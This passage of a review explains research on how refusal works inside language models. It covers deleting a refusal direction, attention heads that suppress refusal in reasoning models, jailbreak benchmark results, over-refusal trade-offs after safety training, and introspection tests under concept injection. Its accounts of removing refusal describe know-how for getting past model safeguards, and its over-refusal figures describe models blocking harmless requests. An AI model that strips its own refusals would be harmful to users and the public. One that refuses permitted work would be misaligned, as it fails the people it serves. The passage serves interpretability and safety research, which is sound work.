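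A real improvement would lower false refusals without lowering justified ones. Joad's results look like a shift in the model's threshold for refusing any request. Deleting the direction for safety refusals brought false refusals close to zero, but refusals of harmful requests collapsed too. Adding a direction raised both.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) identifies a separate direction for false refusals. Deleting it made several chat models answer more harmless requests while they continued to refuse harmful ones. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the share that Llama-2 13B answered rose from 5.5% to 26.7%, though it still refused nearly three quarters of them.

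Zhao's results suggest why this is possible. When models wrongly refused harmless requests, their activations at the end of the user's request resembled those for other harmless requests. The models already had the information they needed to answer correctly, and the mistake seems to arise later, when the model turns its assessment of the request into a response. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal was therefore good at identifying false refusals.

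Removing one direction may not correct all false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds partial support for the idea that these refusals involve different directions in different tasks. Removing a direction found with one kind of harmless request may therefore do little for another kind, and the effect on harmful requests needs to be checked for each direction removed.

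## Attention heads that lower refusal in reasoning models

Removing certain attention heads seems to make some models safer, whereas removing the refusal direction makes a chat model less safe. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) describe these heads in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and call them refusal suppression heads. Removing the heads made harmful answers rarer, but the experiments don't show that the heads respond to refusal; they may just help the model start answering.

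### A sharp fall before the answer

Many reasoning models comply with harmful requests that safer models refuse. Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether these models fail to notice the harm, or notice it and comply anyway. They trained a probe to estimate the probability that a model was about to refuse:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer at one token, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

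The training set had 256 examples. Half were refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench, and the researchers identified these by phrases such as "I'm sorry" near the start of the answer. The other half were harmless requests from the chat dataset UltraChat that the model had answered. For every example, they took h from the last token before the answer. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

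Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the request and the reasoning. In the less safe models, the probe's score on harmful requests rose gradually and leveled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers, and safer models showed little or none of it. They conclude that the less safe models intend to refuse for most of their reasoning, and that something suppresses this intention at the end.

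### Noticing harm or intending to refuse

The plateau is weaker evidence of an intention to refuse than it appears. Every refused request in the training data was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so a probe could score very well just by detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The researchers also trained the probe only on the last token before the answer, then used it on tokens throughout the reasoning. The low score at the end is more trustworthy because the probe was trained at that position.

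Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured harm and refusal separately in *When Thinking Backfires*. They built two probes for Qwen3-4B, one to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and the other to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. During the written reasoning, the first probe still clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, but the second gave overlapping scores to refused and answered ones. If the models with a cliff are similar, a high plateau shows that they have registered the harm but is little evidence of whether they were going to refuse.

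A smaller experiment on a medical model fits this. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that safety concerns appeared in the model's internal states both for 14 harmful requests it refused and for six it answered. In those six cases, no refusal formed at any stage, so the model had none to suppress.

The decision may also come much earlier than the cliff. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the first reasoning token in four newer models. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95 at predicting whether the model would eventually refuse, where 0.5 is chance. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled several answers from each. The answers mostly agreed with one another once a fifth of the reasoning was in place. A reversal in the last few tokens would be unusual in these models, but Yin and colleagues removed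 heads from different ones.

There is evidence from the text itself for one of those models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that stronger model's reasoning). In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave it 313 harmful requests and judged its reasoning and answers separately. About 47% of the answers were unsafe, and the two judgments disagreed in about 24% of cases. Even if every disagreement was safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, about half of the unsafe answers must have followed unsafe reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, has a category for text in which a model acknowledges that it should refuse and then argues against refusing. In cases like these, the reasoning has overridden the refusal well before the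 closing tokens.

### Scoring single heads with the probe

The closing tokens are the same whether or not the request is harmful, yet the cliff appears only on harmful requests. Yin and colleagues infer that some attention heads must be bringing in specific information from earlier in the text. But the same pattern could appear if the closing tokens lowered w · h + b by the same amount on every request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount is 4. On a harmful request, w · h + b might fall from 2 to −2, which would lower the refusal score from 88% to 12%. On a harmless request, it might fall from −4 to −8, which would lower the score from 1.8% to 0.03%, a drop too small to see on a graph.

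To find the heads responsible, the researchers took each head's output at the cliff, converted it into what that head alone adds to the residual stream, and gave the result to the probe without the final σ:

score of a head = w · (what the head adds) + b

Most heads scored near the middle. A small number, mainly in deeper layers, scored very low, and these are the refusal suppression heads.

The probe was trained on whole states, and applying it to single heads causes some problems. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every head, but a head that adds nothing scores b rather than zero, so only the w · (…) term shows which way a head pushes. More seriously, w may point along anything that distinguished the two training classes, including the subject or tone of the request, so a head could score low for reasons unrelated to refusal. A low score on harmful requests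 also doesn't show that the head responds to them, since it might add the same thing on every request.

The score also leaves out indirect effects, so it could easily miss a head that lowers refusal by influencing later heads. Frank's gate head raises refusal in much the same way.

### What happened without the heads

Yin and colleagues removed heads by multiplying their outputs by a factor γ, which they set to 0 (zero ablation). Values between 0 and 1 weaken a head without removing it. They then rescaled the output to keep its size stable. If they rescaled the combined output of a layer's heads, the remaining heads would have become slightly stronger, including any that promote refusal.

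Before any heads were removed, the distilled Llama model gave harmful outputs for 32.0% of the plainly harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did so for 31.2%. On WildJailbreak, where the requests disguise their purpose, the figures were 19.0% and 38.0%. Removing the lowest-scoring 3% of heads brought harmful outputs below 10%. The paper is unclear about whether this means 3% of all heads, but if it does, that is about 31 of the Llama model's 1,024. When 10% were removed, the refusal score at the last token more than doubled.

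The rise in the refusal score is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers picked heads that lowered the score. Removing them should raise it even if no head had any particular role. If 1,024 heads made random contributions with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, their total would have a standard deviation of 32. The lowest 31 would contribute about −2.3 each, so removing them would raise the total by about 70, or more than two of its standard deviations.

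The fall in harmful outputs is much better evidence because a separate model, LlamaGuard-4, classified the outputs instead of the probe. But it checked only for harmful content, and the researchers counted everything else as a refusal, though they noted that some answers are ambiguous. A broken model that writes nonsense would therefore get an excellent safety score. The researchers warn that removing many heads can cause generation to collapse, so they removed at most 3% when measuring outputs. They report general benchmark scores for models they retrained but not for models with heads removed, so we don't know how much the removal damaged the models.

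The main text and appendices also lack a comparison with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, and a test of whether the altered models refuse harmless requests. The comparison would show whether the choice of heads matters, and the test would show whether the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more of everything.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that ablation has limits. Because of superposition, a single vector in the model combines directions that serve different tasks, so removing a head to fix refusal may harm something else. Self-repair could also hide part of a head's effect.

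There seems to be no published replication of the ablation, and even the baselines alone would be worth checking. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two distilled models on JailbreakBench and found harmful outputs for 45% and 59% of requests, compared with 32.0% and 31.2% in the original study. The difference may come from the judge or the settings, but it makes a threshold such as "below 10%" hard to interpret.

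### A signal to start answering

When the reasoning ends, the model has to switch to writing an answer, and some heads presumably help it do this. They would raise the scores of words that begin an answer, making "I'm sorry" less likely. Removing these heads would then increase refusal even though they had never responded to it. They would compete with refusal, like the heads that promote answer letters in Llama-3.1-8B, whose removal let a little refusal return. In that experiment, Epifantsev and colleagues traced the drop in refusal to the instruction to reply with a letter, which had this effect wherever it appeared in the prompt. So asking for an answer in a particular form can weaken refusal by itself.

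Yang and colleagues found a similar effect at the start of reasoning. They measured a refusal signal in distilled models and in ordinary chat models from the same families. The two kinds of model were partly alike while processing a harmful request, but the signal fell sharply in the distilled models at the first token they wrote. In the last layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top of the predictions, while typical openings of a refusal dropped. This happened whether the model went on to refuse or to give a harmful answer, so the drop reflects the start of reasoning rather than a decision to comply. The distilled Llama model also showed a drop on harmless requests.

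How the reasoning opens still affects whether the output is harmful. When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning begin with the word "Safety", harmful outputs on another benchmark fell from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen model.

One of Yin's results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the cliff shrank and refusals became more common. The closing tokens were the same, so a fixed signal to stop and answer can't be the whole cause, and what the model has already written must also matter. Perhaps the heads carry a partly prepared answer from the reasoning to the final position, and longer reasoning gives them more to carry. That would still be competition, much like that from the GPT-J heads that copy wrong labels from the prompt. It would also fit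 the finding in *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) that when the distilled Llama model refuses, its written reasoning reinforces the refusal.

Testing the altered models on harmless requests would help, provided some of the requests sound dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, the heads add 3 to the logit of answering on every request and don't change the logit of refusing.

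| Request | Logit of refusing | Logit of answering, with heads → without | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 4 → 1 | 12% → 73% |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 0 | 4 → 1 | 2% → 27% |
| Plainly harmless | −3 | 4 → 1 | 0.1% → 2% |

Harmful answers fall sharply, and results on ordinary questions hardly change. However, the model now refuses more than a quarter of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, a drawback that appears only in the middle row.

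A high rate of false refusals wouldn't prove that the heads are competitors, though, because removing a suppressor of refusal would also increase both mistaken and justified refusals. A better test is whether the heads counteract refusal more strongly when the refusal signal is stronger, as L10H7 does with a repeated word when GPT-2 Small predicts that word more strongly. Yin and colleagues didn't vary the refusal signal, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

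### Heads that support refusal

Other heads in reasoning models lower refusal. Yan and colleagues studied Qwen3 models, in which users can turn reasoning off. Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with it off. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 23.1% and 7.6%.

With reasoning off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would have been. The refused and answered requests that had overlapped during written reasoning became distinguishable around that space. Yan and colleagues looked for heads in Qwen3-4B that attended strongly to this space on harmful requests, and found them mostly in the lower layers. Removing these heads lowered a measure of refusal more than removing random heads did.

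This study has the random-head control that Yin's lacks, but it measured refusal with a probe, and the published comparison covers only the non-reasoning mode. It also started from where heads attend rather than what they write. The two sets of heads could therefore differ in several ways besides their effect on refusal.

One model can contain both kinds of head. Yin and colleagues found both strongly positive and strongly negative scores among the heads of the distilled models. Whether the model refuses depends on the balance between them and on what the MLPs add, which Yin and colleagues didn't examine.

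### Repair by retraining

Yin and colleagues regard retraining as more practical than removing heads. They used the cliff to choose the training examples. For each of about 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak's training set, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau, then kept the 700 with the largest falls. These are the results for the distilled Llama and Qwen models, in that order:

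| Training examples | Harmful outputs, JailbreakBench | Harmful outputs, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| 700 with the largest falls | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| All | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by a point or less. On a test of school science, one model lost 0.6 points and the other gained 0.7. Training on the full dataset made the models safer still but lowered their MMLU-Pro scores by two points or more.

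Retraining worked with only 700 examples, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to refuse. But the main comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so it isn't clear how much it helped to use the cliff to choose examples. The success of retraining also doesn't show that anything had been suppressing refusal, because training could have made refusals more likely without changing the heads.

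The effect on harmless requests is again unknown, and results from other methods are a reason to check it. Ri and colleagues tested six kinds of safety training on four models. One method cut Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Most of the other methods also improved one rate while worsening the other, or worsened both.

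This trade-off can be avoided. Zhou and colleagues trained a distilled Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters using rewards for recognizing harm early in the reasoning, answering safely, and not refusing harmless requests. Its share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests rose from 79.8% to 95.4%, and its helpfulness score on a difficult set of harmless requests rose from 67.6% to 91.2%.

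## Removing refusal makes a model report injected concepts more often

Deleting the refusal direction also changes how a chat model answers a harmless question about itself. Researchers can alter a model's activations and ask whether it detects a change. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, usually answers no. With the refusal direction deleted, it answered yes about six times as often, mostly when researchers had altered its activations. Refusal may have been suppressing an ability to detect the change, or the deletion may just have made the model more likely to answer yes.

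### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026) introduced the test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's residual stream on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Injecting the concept means adding this vector v to the stream h at one layer, with a strength α:

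h′ = h + αv

The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

Naming the concept is weak evidence that a model detected the injection, because adding a vector for bread makes any model more likely to talk about bread. Answering "yes" when asked about an injection is stronger evidence, since bread has no obvious connection with being tampered with. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

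There were already signs that refusal might be involved. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey suggested that something like a refusal impulse could be masking detection in such cases. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better, though some of these variants also reported injections that had not happened.

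### Detection with the refusal direction deleted

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this denial is a form of refusal. To test this on Gemma 3 27B, they found the refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had, and deleted it. A language model judged the answers.

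| | Intact model | Refusal direction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names the concept correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injection when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

These figures are for injections of strength 2, because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. The intact model did better at strength 4, detecting 38% of injections on average, so the table's comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

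The researchers repeated the experiment on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, using a simpler form of deletion for these four models and Gemma. They scored each model by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. At each model's best combination of layer and strength, removing refusal raised this score by between 14.6 points in OLMo and 58.2 in Gemma. Deleting a random direction usually produced no gain. Picking the best combination inflates these gains, and the average gain at strength 2 was negligible in OLMo and 32.9 points in Gemma. Each combination had only ten trials without an injection, too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

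In another experiment, Macar and colleagues left the refusal direction intact and trained the five models further on about 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the preferred answers claimed some functional counterpart to human feelings and the rejected ones denied it, the detection score at strength 2 rose in all five models, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to prefer emotional wording sharply raised false alarms, while training them to prefer tentative wording had no effect. This suggests that learned denial of inner states makes models report injected concepts less often, and that the main result isn't just a side effect of deleting a direction.

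### Better detection or a lower criterion

Signal detection theory measures the criterion c, which is how much evidence the model needs before it says "yes", separately from d′, the measure of separation introduced earlier. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of injections the model reports, and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A larger c means a stronger bias against answering "yes".

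The theory seems to describe language models reasonably well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. When the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion shifted in two thirds of the 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same.

Macar and colleagues do not report d′, so this calculation is not theirs. For the model without its refusal direction, z(63.8%) is 0.35 and z(7.3%) is −1.45, so d′ is 1.81. For the intact model, z(10.8%) is −1.24, but z(0%) is minus infinity. The intact model could still give occasional false alarms despite a measured rate of zero, so the calculation has to assume some small true rate.

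| Model | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.1% (assumed) | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Intact | 0.3% (assumed) | 1.51 | 1.99 |
| Intact | 0.5% (assumed) | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 7.3% (measured) | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion falls a long way whatever false-alarm rate is assumed for the intact model, but separation might have improved by about half a unit or not at all, depending on that rate. Separation would be unchanged if the true rate were about 0.12%, or one false alarm in 850 trials, and it would take thousands of trials without an injection to tell whether the intact model is above or below that. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) counted three false alarms from the same model in 972 trials, or 0.3%, but they used a different prompt and showed it images.

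So a lower criterion alone can explain the figures. The score that Macar and colleagues used for the other models, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, can't rule this out either, because it can rise when only the criterion changes. If d′ stays at 1.81 while the criterion drops enough to raise hits from 10.8% to 63.8%, the score rises from 10.7 points to 56.5.

The intact model must have had information about the injections that rarely affected its answers, because turning 7.3% of its "no" answers into "yes" at random would have raised the hit rate only to 17.3%. This fits the researchers' hypothesis quite well. The question, which is the same on every trial, would trigger a learned habit of denying thoughts, and that habit would suppress "yes" answers equally with and without an injection. Removing it would then lower the criterion and leave d′ unchanged.

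The model's reports named the right concept about as often after the deletion (38%, or 24.1 out of 63.8) as before it (43%, or 4.6 out of 10.8), so the extra reports carry information about what the researchers injected. They are weaker evidence that the model detected the injection, because a model that said "yes" for any reason would often go on to name the right concept. When Macar and colleagues made the intact model begin its reply by claiming to detect a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time at strength 4.

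The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of trial. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at d′/2 and −d′/2. Equal spread is doubtful here. At strength 4, the intact Gemma never detected 63 of the 500 concepts and detected 55 others at least 90% of the time, so the evidence probably varies more on trials with an injection. If the spread were 1.5 times as large on those trials, a change of criterion alone could explain the results only if the intact model's false-alarm rate were about 0.006%. At any higher rate, separation must have improved too.

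### Features that favor "no"

Macar and colleagues also looked for the parts of Gemma that determine whether it answers "yes" or "no". They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate a model's MLPs using many small features. Some features in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates, promote "No". They are most active without an injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger.

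Features in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection, have the opposite pattern. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Many respond to particular subjects, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and there are hundreds of thousands of them. An injection seems to change the answer as follows:

1. The injected vector activates evidence carriers.
2. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of the gates.
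3. "No" loses support, so "Yes" can win.

This is disinhibition inside the intact model. When the researchers removed the evidence carriers' response to an injection, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled. By contrast, removing the response of the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" hardly affected detection. The model's answer seems to depend mainly on how strongly its features promote "No".

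The gates don't quite fit the definition of a suppressor used so far, because they promote an answer of their own and weaken when the signal arrives. The evidence carriers fit it better, because they suppress the gates.

One result looks backward. Ablating the top gates lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, although removing support for "No" ought to raise it. The explanation is the replacement value. In this study, ablating a feature means resetting it to its activity in a run without an injection:

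change in MLP output = (activity without injection − current activity) × feature's output vector

As a made-up example, suppose a gate's activity is 10 without an injection and 3 with one. The reset returns it to 10, restoring the support for "No". Zero ablation would lower it to 0, which should weaken that support. Macar and colleagues lowered the gates' activity in runs without an injection by copying in values from runs with one. The model then falsely reported injections up to 25.1% of the time.

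After the refusal direction was deleted, the most important gates still responded to injections in the same way, and the MLP in layer 45 still had the largest effect on detection of any single component. The intact model therefore seems to have two separate inhibitions that suppress a "yes" answer, and deleting the refusal direction removes only one.

This kind of inhibition also helps make the reports informative. Before chat training, Gemma's base version reported injections about 40% of the time when they happened and 42.3% of the time when they didn't. The gate pattern was much weaker in that model. OLMo's developers have released versions from each stage of training, and moderate detection with almost no false alarms first appeared after preference training.

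Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that a transcoder only approximates the model and that a language model is an unreliable judge of free-form answers. They avoid both problems by studying attention heads and asking models which of ten tokens, if any, the researchers had altered. In each of three models from different families, they found groups of 32 heads that affected whether the model reported any change. Resetting these heads to their no-injection outputs reduced reports even when later heads still carried information about which token was altered. This supports the idea of a separate control over reporting. Macar and colleagues had found no individual head that mattered much, but Zou and colleagues selected their heads as a group and studied different models.

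### A trained vector

Gemma also reported more injections when Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector at layer 29 on every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false alarms. Training could discourage false alarms directly because it included trials without an injection, where the right answer was "no". The result is good evidence that the model has usable information about injections, but it doesn't show what normally keeps that information out of its answers. The vector contains a general push toward "yes", and the most important gate was less active with it in place.

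The vector did not improve the model's knowledge of itself in general. In one test, the model had to recognize text that someone else had written into its side of the conversation. With the vector, the share of inserted text it caught fell from 36.3% to 16.1%, and its false alarms fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. By the same formula as before, d′ fell from about 1.24 to 0.88, so the model had become worse at distinguishing inserted text from its own and more inclined to claim text as its own. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to exam questions.

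### Detection that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. Its answer could therefore depend only on what it had stored while processing the earlier text. The model almost always answered no, and an injection raised the average probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

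The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model. From about layer 48 of 64, an injection made "yes" more likely, and its probability could approach 100% around layers 58 to 62. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two much larger models. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered this ratio.

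These results look as if the model forms an answer and then suppresses it, but the logit lens doesn't show which part of the model causes the decline or why. The last layer of GPT-2 Small lowers the probability of correct capital cities in a similar way, partly by promoting common words. Probes don't identify the cause either. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes recovered information about an intervention even though the model's own reports were unreliable.

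The right prompt can make a model better at reporting injections. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. An injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. (These factors are rough because they come from averages over nine concepts.) Removing a fixed bias against "yes" would have multiplied the odds equally in both kinds of trial and left those factors unchanged, so the document must have made the answer depend more on the injection. The refusal results don't require such a change. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where chance is 50%.

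### A general push toward "yes"

The injected vector might push the model toward "yes" whatever the question. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the model would still have many hits and few false alarms, and so a high d′, without detecting anything. Researchers can check by injecting a concept and asking an unrelated question whose answer is clearly no.

Lindsey did this with Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest injections at the first layer raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Yet the model could pick out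 which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A push toward "yes" can't help with that task, so the model had information about the injection even though its yes-or-no answers weren't evidence of it.

Plain factual questions may be too easy a control. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on them, but a shift of up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Lederman and Mahowald asked stranger questions in the same style as the injection prompt. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported injections more often than that, so they conclude that some real detection remains. But 74.8% of its wrong guesses about the concept were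 "apple", which suggests that the model often detects something unusual without identifying the concept.

Macar and colleagues argue that injecting a concept into the intact Gemma doesn't simply push the model toward "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detects well and injected the difference between the two vectors, in both directions. If detection depended on a push along one direction, reversing the vector should turn a push toward "yes" into a push toward "no". The model reported an injection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs.

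The altered Gemma could still be more susceptible to such a push than the intact one. Asking it unrelated questions during injections would help settle whether its 63.8% reflects detection.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show that the effect of pushing a model toward reporting injections can depend heavily on the prompt. They found a direction at layer 45 of Gemma 3 27B that leads toward reporting an injection, and pushed the model along it. When the prompt asked about injections before asking what was in the image, the model reported no injections without the push and 80% of them with it. In 38.7% of trials with the push, it named the right concept without also claiming to see it. It gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. When the prompt asked about the image first, the same push produced false alarms 83% of the time, and the model reported invented thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

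Deleting the refusal direction can also make a model worse at reporting on itself. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) made models begin their answers to harmful requests with words the researchers had chosen, then asked the models whether they had meant to say that. They measured how much more often a model claimed its natural answers than the forced ones. Deleting the refusal direction brought this difference close to zero in all six models. In Gemma 3 27B, it fell to 2.4 points, compared with an average of 17.6 after deleting random directions. When Gemma models disowned forced answers before the deletion, they most often cited a failure of their safety protocols, so refusal probably helped them recognize those answers as not their own.

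## How to tell a suppressor from other causes of improvement

Gemma reports more injected concepts without its refusal direction, but this alone doesn't show that refusal had been suppressing those reports. The British psychologist Richard Gregory objected to inferring suppression in this way decades before there were language models. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he imagines removing a resistor from a radio, which then starts to howl. It doesn't follow that the resistor was a howl suppressor. Gregory says many neurologists make this mistake when a patient develops a new symptom after losing part of the brain.

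A radio amplifies a weak signal, and a little of its output can leak back to the input. Suppose a resistor sets the amplifier's strength so that each trip around this loop multiplies the leak by 0.8. The leak then dies away. If removing the resistor raises the factor to 1.2, the leak grows with every trip until the loudspeaker howls. The resistor had only been setting the amplifier's strength and never responded to a howl, since there was no howl until it was removed.

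Gregory argues that removing a part leaves a different machine, in which all the other parts work under new conditions. This applies to improvements as well as symptoms. When Lucie 7B's exam score rose after it lost eight layers, the higher score came from a new network made of the remaining layers, so the old network needn't have contained a better answer that something was blocking.

### Double dissociations and Donkey Kong transistors

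Neurologists have a stronger argument than the single lesion. In a double dissociation, damage to area *a* impairs task A but not task B, and damage to area *b* impairs B but not A. This seems to show that the two areas do different jobs. But Young, Hilgetag and Scannell questioned even this inference in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000). In related work, they built models of the brain's orienting system that reproduced paradoxical effects of lesions, and used them to show why single and double dissociations can both mislead.

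Sprague's second operation showed that a cat can turn toward things on its right without its left visual cortex, although the first had seemed to show that it couldn't.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, they removed each of the 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games but not others.

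These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection with any game. A neuroscientist might still label one a Donkey Kong transistor, so Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". They partly blame the choice of behavior. If the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running games, lesions might have revealed more about which transistors perform it.

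Their experiment recorded only whether a game started, so it could detect losses but not improvements. Its lesson still applies to a head whose removal raises one benchmark score. Like a video game, a benchmark draws on many simple operations at once, so a head can affect the score without having a function specific to the ability the benchmark is named for.

Researchers rarely have to rely on removal alone. An engineer could find out what Gregory's resistor does by measuring the current through it. Young and colleagues' models also suggested more reliable ways to assign functions to parts. McDougall and colleagues knew what L10H7 reads and writes as well as what happens when it is removed, and their case for copy suppression would be much weaker with only the ablation.

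### Seven tests

The most informative test is whether the part responds to the signal it supposedly suppresses. Researchers can check this by varying the signal while leaving the part unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, attention head L10H7 responds to its signal, whereas the last MLP's push toward common words is fixed.

The part should also act against the signal directly. McDougall and colleagues separated the paths by which L10H7 affects the output and found that most of its effect on the loss comes through the direct path to the logits rather than through later layers. In Gupta's Pythia models, someone using the score alone would have picked out the heads that activated the suppressors instead of the suppressors themselves.

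The next test is dose. A suppressor should have a larger effect when the signal is stronger, as many of the units studied by Ahmad and colleagues did. The effect should be measured in logits, because on a graph of probabilities a constant effect can seem to vary with the strength of the prediction. For example, a part that always subtracts 2 from a word's logit will cut its probability from 50% to 12%, but only from 99% to 93%. Dose can also be evidence against suppression, as when stimulation meant to excite the prefrontal cortex and stimulation meant to inhibit it both improved pattern learning.

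If the removed part was a suppressor, random removals of the same size shouldn't produce the same improvement. The experiment on simulated aphasia failed this test, because deleting random directions reversed the lesions' effects almost as often as deleting the matched direction. Sprague's result does better on this test, because later researchers tried many other second lesions in cats and most didn't produce the improvement.

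A suppressor that developed through training should be useful somewhere, so removing it should make the network worse on a broad range of inputs. GPT-2 Small gets slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without L10H7. Passing this test is weak evidence of suppression by itself, because a part that is useful for other tasks will pass too. The test is better for ruling out a supposed suppressor that does nothing.

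Restoring the part should bring the suppression back. Researchers can test this in cats by letting a cooled brain area warm up. But this test doesn't rule out the resistor, since putting it back stops the howl. A stricter test restores only the proposed function, as McDougall and colleagues did when they reduced the attention head L10H7 to copy suppression. Restricting only where the head reads from kept 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only what it writes kept 81.1%, so most of what their account leaves out is in what the head writes. This comparison uses the lenient version of the reading restriction, which keeps the head's own attention pattern. Jonas and Kording discuss a similar standard for brains, under which we understand a region once we could replace it with an artificial one.

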